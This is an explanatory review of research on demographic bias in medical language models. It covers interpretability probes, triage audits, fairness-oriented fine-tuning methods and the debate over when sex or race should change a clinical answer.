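As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one prompt into another and observe how the output changes. If copying the activation for "male" into a prompt about a disease makes the model describe a male patient, the patched part of the model evidently influences which sex the model gives the patient.

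In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, to invent patients. Women made up 98 percent of the invented patients with sarcoidosis and 94 percent of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 64 and 76 percent of real US patients.

They took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it into the prompt for an invented patient, trying one token and one layer at a time. They measured the effect as

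rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability that the model states the patient's gender as "Male". A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the probability rose to 100 percent.

The effect was strongest in layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. Inserting the activation at its normal strength did not reliably change the patient's sex, but doubling it made every patient male and barely affected the quality of the text. An activation taken from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also worked. At five times its normal strength, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. The model therefore seems to represent sex in much the same way in medicine as elsewhere.

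Race was harder to locate than sex. Both layer 4 and layers 18 to 20 influenced it, and patching a single layer had less effect than it did for sex. Patching several neighbouring layers together had more effect than patching one.

The researchers then used patching to assign a sex or race to patients in 1,000 hospital summaries that mentioned anxiety. OLMo classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the assigned sex was female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when the assigned race was Black rather than White. These are averages over four prompts, with variation of 2.2 and 5.8 points respectively. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so some of the difference between the sexes may reflect medical knowledge.

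Patching also changed the correct diagnosis's position in the model's list of possibilities, by an average of 0.24 places for sex and 0.08 for race. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from 500 lists for a single case. Such a test can show that the model treats that case differently, but not how often this would happen with other patients.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a list of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this method to the 2- and 9-billion-weight chat versions of Google's Gemma 2. In each model, they searched for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or White.

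The best feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This feature alone predicted race with scores of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is chance), although only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race.

The researchers then strengthened the feature for Black patients and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor. However, the feature for Black patients also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it may have introduced those ideas along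 with race. A record that simply describes a patient as Black might have a much smaller effect.

Turning the feature off reduced racial stereotypes when the models invented patients, and it worked better than telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction added | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
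| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The method largely failed on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to assess real hospital summaries for the same three conditions and to decide whether patients in the Q-Pain cases should get pain medication. They labelled each patient Black or White and compared the log-odds of a "yes" answer. All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial difference. The largest difference was 0.51, for uterine fibroids, which is enough to raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 62 percent. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

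Turning off every feature the researchers identified as related to race reduced the difference by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not help in the other three tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five tests, but it over-corrected for cocaine abuse. The researchers suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, turning off enough features to remove its influence could also damage the model's medical reasoning.

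### Looking inside a base model and its medical version

Ahsan and her colleagues examined only general chat models in these two studies, so they did not show what medical training changes inside a model. Their methods would suit a comparison between a medically adapted model and its base model, because the two usually have the same layers and vocabulary.

Researchers could repeat the patching test on both models and check whether sex still has its strongest effect in the same layer. They could then copy the activation for a disease's name from the base model into the adapted one. If the adapted model's invented patients returned to the base model's mix of men and women, medical training must have changed how the model represents the disease. If the mix stayed the same, the change would probably be in later layers or at other tokens.

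Sparse autoencoders could show whether a feature for Black patients responds to more diagnoses after medical training. Ahsan and Wallace used autoencoders trained on the base Gemma 2 models to examine the chat versions, so each version may not need its own autoencoder. But an autoencoder trained on the base model has no feature for a concept that emerged only during medical training. Researchers would need to check how accurately it reconstructs the adapted model's activations before relying on the comparison.

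Such tests could also help distinguish between the explanations. If medical training only weakened a model's neutrality, the internal links between diseases and groups should look much the same in the base and fine-tuned models, even though their answers differ. An overall similarity score would not establish this, because models with very similar layers can behave very differently. Researchers would need to test the particular activations that affect how the models handle sex and race.

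## Fine-tuning that reduces the influence of demographics

The clearest evidence that medical fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to demographics comes from training on a single task, triage. In triage, a nurse decides how urgently each emergency department patient needs care. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who probably need no tests or treatment.

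### Triage in a children's emergency department

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* is a matched comparison between Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba, and a version of it that researchers at Virginia Tech and two children's hospitals tuned for triage. They trained this version with QLoRA on 117,247 case descriptions written by a language model, each paired with the urgency level a nurse had assigned, and on 245 expert-curated cases in the style of the index's handbook. The training loss counted only the urgency level.

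Both versions rated each of 352 emergency department visits, first alone and then with one phrase added, such as "Requires interpreter at triage". The 39 phrases covered race, language, insurance, housing and other circumstances, but not sex. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details. Both Qwen models gave identical ratings in five repeated runs, so random variation does not explain the changes.

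Adding a phrase changed 16.02 percent of the base model's ratings and 5.27 percent of the tuned model's, a drop of about two-thirds. These overall figures must not be plain averages of the paper's results for individual phrases, which would be about 20 and 6 percent, also a drop of about two-thirds. For phrases about race and language alone, the share of ratings that changed fell from 19.2 to 4.6 percent.

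Added text of any kind accounted for much of the base model's sensitivity. Describing the child as White changed 15.9 percent of its ratings, and describing the child as Black changed 19.0 percent. The researchers did not test a neutral phrase, so the differences between paired phrases are a better guide to bias than the totals. The table shows the percentage of children whose rating became less or more urgent.

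| Added phrase | Base, less urgent | Base, more urgent | Tuned, less urgent | Tuned, more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| No insurance | 14.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
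| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The base model mostly rated children as less urgent if they were described as speaking English and more urgent if they were described as needing an interpreter. After tuning, the two descriptions had nearly the same effect. Tuning changed the effect of housing even more. In the base model, the share of children rated less urgent minus the share rated more urgent was 17.6 points with stable housing and −13.1 with unstable housing. Tuning reduced this gap from 30.7 points to 3.7. The base model showed little difference between Black and White children, so there was little racial bias for tuning to remove.

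A model could also score well on this test by ignoring everything after the main case description, so the researchers tested the effect of adding signs of real danger. The tuned model raised the urgency of every child who was having a seizure on arrival, while the base model did so for 85.8 percent. For severe, inconsolable pain, tuning increased the figure from 63.9 to 89.8 percent. Training therefore made the model more responsive to clinical findings and less responsive to social details.

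Part of the improvement may come from learning to answer one fixed question. The base model seems to be the version of Qwen2.5-7B without chat training. But chat training alone does not seem to produce the same stability, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger chat model, changed 22.8 percent of its ratings when the researchers added race or language.

### Remaining differences and nurses' labels

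The tuned model still treated some circumstances unequally. It lowered the urgency of 5.1 percent of children (18) when the phrase described a neighbourhood with little deprivation, but 1.1 percent (4) when it described a highly deprived one. The base model's figures were 13.6 and 7.4 percent, so after tuning the gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio. The researchers call this difference potentially harmful because a lower rating can mean a longer wait, in this case for children from better-off areas.

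The tuned model also lowered urgency more often than it raised it when other phrases said the child had commercial insurance, a regular doctor or no psychiatric history. This suggests that the model may treat any reassuring detail, medical or not, as a sign that the child is less ill.

Fine-tuning made at least one problem worse. How busy a department is has no bearing on how ill a child is, but when the phrase described a busy night or weekend, the tuned model lowered the urgency of 10.5 percent of children, up from 7.1 percent for the base model.

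When the researchers repeated the test on 245 handbook-style cases from another source, race or language changed 3.5 percent of the tuned model's ratings and 15.5 percent of the base model's. This is weaker support than it appears, because the training data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same ones, the tuned model had already been trained on the right answers.

The nurses' labels are a more serious concern. The researchers cite studies that found differences in triage ratings by sex, race, language and insurance, and warn that the tuned model may have inherited them. Their own test could miss this kind of bias. Nurses might, for example, tend to underrate pain in children whose parents describe it through an interpreter, and record it in vaguer words. A model trained on those ratings would learn that vague descriptions of pain mean low urgency, and would underrate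 the same children even if it ignored every explicit mention of language. Detecting this would require comparing the model's ratings with what later happened to each child.

### MedGemma and other medical models in the audit

The audit covered several medical models besides the tuned Qwen. The next table shows how often phrases about race or language changed each model's rating, and how often they changed it by more than one level. GPT-OSS is a family of open general-purpose models from OpenAI.

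| Model | Type | Ratings changed | Changed by more than one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B tuned for triage | Medical | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | Medical | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | Medical | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 52.8% | 19.7% |
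| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | Medical | 71.7% | 54.9% |

MedGemma-27B-IT changed its rating in about 40 percent of these tests, twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers did not test the Gemma model that Google built MedGemma from, so this result does not show that medical training added bias. Comparing MedGemma with the other general models does not show it either, because their rates ranged from 19 to 58 percent.

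The size of MedGemma-27B-IT's changes also suggests a problem other than prejudice, namely that the model struggled with the task or the format of the prompt. A mild prejudice would mostly move borderline cases to the next level, but almost three-quarters of the model's changes were by more than one level, compared with 8 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. On the tidier handbook cases, only 3.3 percent of MedGemma-27B-IT's ratings changed by more than one level.

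### Finding patients' social needs

Fine-tuning on a narrow task has produced a similar result in another area. Patients who have lost their job or cannot get to the clinic may need a social worker's help, but hospitals mostly record such problems in free text. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's general-purpose Flan-T5 models to find mentions of employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support in cancer patients' notes. In one test, their models identified 93.8 percent of the patients with a social problem in their notes, while the hospital's diagnostic codes identified 2.0 percent.

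The researchers then added the patient's race or ethnicity and gender to such synthetic sentences. The tuned models changed their label for 14.3 percent of the sentences, compared with 21.5 percent for ChatGPT. When the task was to find only harmful circumstances, the tuned models changed 9.9 percent of their labels and ChatGPT changed 18.2 percent. Both differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT also changed its answer more often when the added gender was female than when it was male.

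The bias test shows that a small tuned model can be steadier than a much larger general one, but not whether tuning made it steadier, because the test did not include Flan-T5 before tuning. Some of the advantage may also come from accuracy, since models that do a task well tend to change their answers less often after any edit. On the broader task, the tuned model scored 0.92 out of 1, and the ChatGPT models scored between 0.82 and 0.88.

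A rate of 14.3 percent is still high for a task where demographics should hardly matter. A sentence saying that a patient has no way to get to appointments means the same thing whether the patient is a Hispanic woman or a White man, and a wrong label could keep either of them from getting a referral.

### Training on balanced versions of each case

None of the training described so far was designed to make models fairer. A simple way to do this is to train the model on several versions of the same case, changing the patient's demographics but keeping the correct answer the same. The patient's sex or race then doesn't help predict the answer, so training doesn't reinforce using it.

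Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the influence of demographics by fine-tuning on difficult multiple-choice cases from the *JAMA* medical journals. They removed cases about pregnancy and women's health, then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of the rest and gave the patients one of five ethnicities or none. They fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o mini on 1,409 of these examples to give the letter of the correct answer. The table shows each group's accuracy in percentage points, relative to cases that did not state a gender or an ethnicity.

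| Patient described as | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Benkirane and her co-authors conclude that tuning reduced gender bias but made ethnic bias worse. Their main measure, SkewSize, summarises how lopsided the effects of a demographic label are across the possible answers, and its ideal value is zero. SkewSize went from −0.25 to −0.02 for gender and from −0.49 to 0.60 for ethnicity.

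The improvement for gender is smaller than these scores suggest. After fine-tuning, the gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 to 1.0 points, but accuracy for both fell below that for patients with no stated gender. The largest gap among the three versions grew from 2.5 to 3.5 points.

For ethnicity, the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 5.9 to 7.9 points. Black patients went from the highest accuracy of the five groups to the lowest. This is surprising because the training data were balanced, but it may be partly due to chance. The test set came from only 96 original cases, with roughly 250 versions per ethnicity. If one answer in ten differs between two versions of a case, the standard error is about 2 points for a gap between two groups and about 2.8 points for a change in that gap. The fall of 4.9 points for Black patients is less than twice the latter. The paper does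 not report overall accuracy before and after tuning, so the effect on patients as a whole is unclear.

The researchers also tuned a separate copy of the model to write explanations, and measured whether its wording was more associated with men or women. Explanations about female patients had leaned strongly feminine, and tuning reduced their score from 3.02 to 0.13. But the wording shifted towards the masculine for every ethnicity, and in cardiology, where it already leaned masculine, it became more so. It is hard to tell how much these shifts matter to patients, since an explanation can sound masculine and still recommend the right treatment.

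### Training on preferences

Balanced training needs a correct answer for every case. Preference training can do without one. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, a second paper by the team that tested Meditron on pain relief, used a larger "teacher" model to judge the answers of the model they wanted to improve. Their method has five steps:

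1. Take a medical question with no demographic details, and record the teacher's answer.
2. Pick a sex, race or ethnicity at random, and have the teacher add it to the question.
3. Ask the target model the altered question twice.
4. Mark whichever of the two answers is closer in meaning to the teacher's answer as the better one.
5. Train the target model to prefer it.

They used about 1,500 questions, with Google's Gemini as the teacher. For the last step they used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two answers:

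loss = −log σ(β × [average log p(better) − average log p(worse)] − γ)

The constant γ sets how much higher the better answer must score than the worse one. Averaging over tokens keeps an answer from scoring higher just because it is short.

The researchers trained two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two medical ones, Meditron 7B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Before training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 points between demographic groups in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in the worst one. Meditron showed significant differences on pain relief. After training, the largest difference between groups fell for every model and task, and Meditron's differences on pain relief were no longer significant. No model's accuracy on 500 PubMedQA questions dropped much.

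Each model serves as its own baseline, so this is good evidence that the training changed how the models respond to demographics. Why it worked is less clear. The two answers in each pair respond to the same altered question, so the training never directly compares a Black patient with a White one. The researchers acknowledge that both answers may be fair, or both unfair. The method also worked nearly as well when each model acted as its own teacher. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to answer as if the question contained no demographic details, and not just from copying a fairer model.

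A floor effect could also explain some of the improvement, because training may have made the models so unlikely to refuse pain medication that the groups had little room to differ. Comparing the average refusal rates before and after training would show how much this matters.

### Teaching a model when to refuse

*Detecting Bias and Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Zahraei and Shakeri, 2024) presents BiasMD, a set of 6,007 questions. Each question mentions two people from different groups and prompts the model to guess which of them has some problem. The correct response is always to decline to guess because there isn't enough information.

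EthiClinician is a version of ChatDoctor, a medical model based on Meta's first Llama, that was further trained on about half of these questions. ChatDoctor declined none of the test questions, while EthiClinician declined almost all of them and GPT-4 declined 90.1 percent. But a program that refused every question, including every medical one, would score 100 percent on this test.

In DiseaseMatcher, a second question set, a model reads the symptoms of two patients and decides which is more likely to have a given disease. Every question has an answer, but Llama 2 7B declined 66.1 percent of them. Its accuracy was 36.5 percent when the question gave no demographic details and 1.0 percent when it mentioned the patients' religious or political beliefs. Patients are worse off if mentioning their religion stops a model from answering.

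Zahraei and Shakeri therefore trained EthiClinician on both sets, so that it could not do well by refusing everything. The table shows its accuracy on DiseaseMatcher, in percent.

| Model | Overall | No details given | Race given | Beliefs given | First patient correct | Second patient correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | 51.4 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 92.8 | 10.1 |
| EthiClinician | 92.5 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
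| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 84.9 |

Mentioning a patient's beliefs lowered ChatDoctor's accuracy by 5.4 points and EthiClinician's by 1.4. However, ChatDoctor performed close to chance and picked the first patient nearly every time, so its drop is weak evidence of bias. Most of EthiClinician's gain over ChatDoctor came from learning to do the task.

The two question sets also look very different, so EthiClinician could have learned to refuse one format and answer the other without learning anything general about when demographics are relevant. The researchers tested it on held-out questions from the same two sets, which would not reveal this. They acknowledge that such narrow training may make the model worse at other tasks.

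### Newer methods for medical images

Much of the recent work on fairness-directed training uses models that read medical images. Their inputs often contain no written demographic details to swap, so the usual aim is equal accuracy across groups. This differs from giving the same answer after a swap, because a model could ignore the word "woman" and still miss more tumours in women.

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, try to remove demographic information from a model's internal representations while they train it to write X-ray reports or answer questions about skin images. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's age, sex and race from those representations. The researchers then freeze the classifier and adjust the main model to reduce

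average log φ(own label | own image) − average log φ(own label | another patient's image)

where φ is the probability that the classifier gives to a patient's true group. If the representation of a patient's own image predicts the group no better than someone else's does, the difference is zero. The two steps alternate throughout training, alongside the ordinary loss for writing accurate reports.

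*Hurtful Words* also used a second network to remove gender from a model's representations, but a new classifier could still detect gender in them. Bhosale and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups on their datasets and better scores on measures that combine accuracy and fairness. They also report a trade-off between narrowing the gaps and overall performance. One reason to expect this trade-off is that age and sex carry information about many diseases, and a model that discards them may lose some of that information.

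Another approach gives more weight to patients the model handles badly. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, adapted a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and training favours the correct ones. They divide the training signal for each group by

T = √N × r

where N is the number of examples from the group and r is the model's average reward on them. Small groups and difficult ones therefore count for more. If one group has 100 times as many examples as another and the model does equally well on both, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1 to about 9 percent.

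Dai and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B and another medical model, QoQ-Med3-8B, on seven sets of images, and compared their method with the ordinary version, GRPO. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | F1 | Largest F1 gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 76.6% | 0.301 | 0.092 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO | 78.7% | 0.302 | 0.053 |
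| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 80.0% | 0.312 | 0.080 |
| MedGemma-4B | EQPO | 81.8% | 0.322 | 0.072 |
| MedGemma-4B | EQPO without demographic labels | 79.2% | 0.351 | 0.107 |

The gap shrank by 43 percent for QoQ-Med3, with no loss of accuracy, but by only 9 percent for MedGemma, where two other measures of fairness got slightly worse. The paper does not compare either model before and after reinforcement learning, so the results show that EQPO is fairer than GRPO but not that it made the models fairer than they were before training.

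Hospitals often lack demographic records, so the researchers also tried grouping patients by how well the model did on them. In their summary for MedGemma, they report a 27.2 percent improvement in predictive parity (whether a positive diagnosis is equally reliable in every group) and a 12.5 percent rise in F1 "even without any demographic labels". The parity improvement came from a training run with labels, while the F1 rise came from a separate run without them, which had worse parity than GRPO.

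That run also had the highest F1 in the table and the widest gap between groups, yet it scored best for MedGemma on a combined measure of F1 and fairness. Such measures typically divide the overall score by one plus the gap, so a modest gain in performance can outweigh a larger gap. A hospital choosing a model for fairness would do better to look at the gap and the overall score separately.

### When a model should not ignore sex or race

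Most of these methods treat it as a mistake when a model changes its answer because the patient's demographics changed, but in medicine the change is sometimes correct. For example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is below the usual lower limit for men (13) but above the limit for women who are not pregnant (12), so a model that gives the same verdict for both is wrong about one of them.

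A model that ignores sex loses accuracy when the correct answer depends on it. Suppose a test contains a male and a female version of every case, and the correct answer differs between them in a share d of the cases. The model gives both versions the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong in each of those cases. Its error rate over all versions is therefore at least d/2. If sex matters in 10 percent of cases, the error rate is at least 5 percent.

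None of the accuracy checks above would reliably detect this loss. Poulain and colleagues used questions about research abstracts, which seldom depend on one patient's sex. Benkirane and colleagues removed the cases about pregnancy and women's health, where sex matters most, although they note that sex also affects many laboratory values. Zahraei and Shakeri assigned race and beliefs at random in DiseaseMatcher, which teaches a model that these attributes never help to identify a disease.

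Preference training could also make answers vaguer. If someone asks whether a haemoglobin level of 12.5 is normal without giving the patient's sex, a good teacher replies that it depends. A model trained to match that reply might still hedge when told that the patient is a man. Poulain and colleagues recognise the general problem and recommend first checking that the right answer to each question is the same for all groups. They give pregnancy complications as an example where it is not.

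*Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) makes a similar objection to fairness methods that assume a treatment suits every group equally well. It calls that assumption irrational for age, because treating an old and a young patient identically can neglect dignity and quality of life. It calls the assumption controversial for race, because researchers still debate whether there are genetic differences between racial groups that affect disease. The kidney equations are a reason for caution about applying this objection to race, because medical organisations have since dropped the equations' race adjustment, and a model that ignored race would have correctly omitted it.

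Researchers have begun to study this ability to recognise when groups should and should not be treated differently, which they call "difference awareness". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that the field has concentrated on identical treatment partly because it is easy to measure. It also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is itself discrimination. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), recent studies have consistently found that current models do badly on tasks that require this ability, and forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors.

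Removing sex and race from the patient's record before the model reads it does not solve the problem either. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites evidence that the names of medicines and the wording of complaints can still reveal a patient's demographics. The model then loses details it could use properly but keeps some of the clues that can bias it. Zahraei and Shakeri add that deleting race can hide inequality instead of correcting it. A hospital that keeps no record of race cannot check whether its software fails one group more often.

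A better training set would contain pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex or race. In most pairs the correct answer would stay the same, but in the rest it would change for a documented medical reason, such as a different normal range or the possibility of pregnancy. A model could then do well only by learning when the difference matters. Researchers could score the two kinds of pair separately, much as the triage researchers checked that their model still reacted to a seizure.
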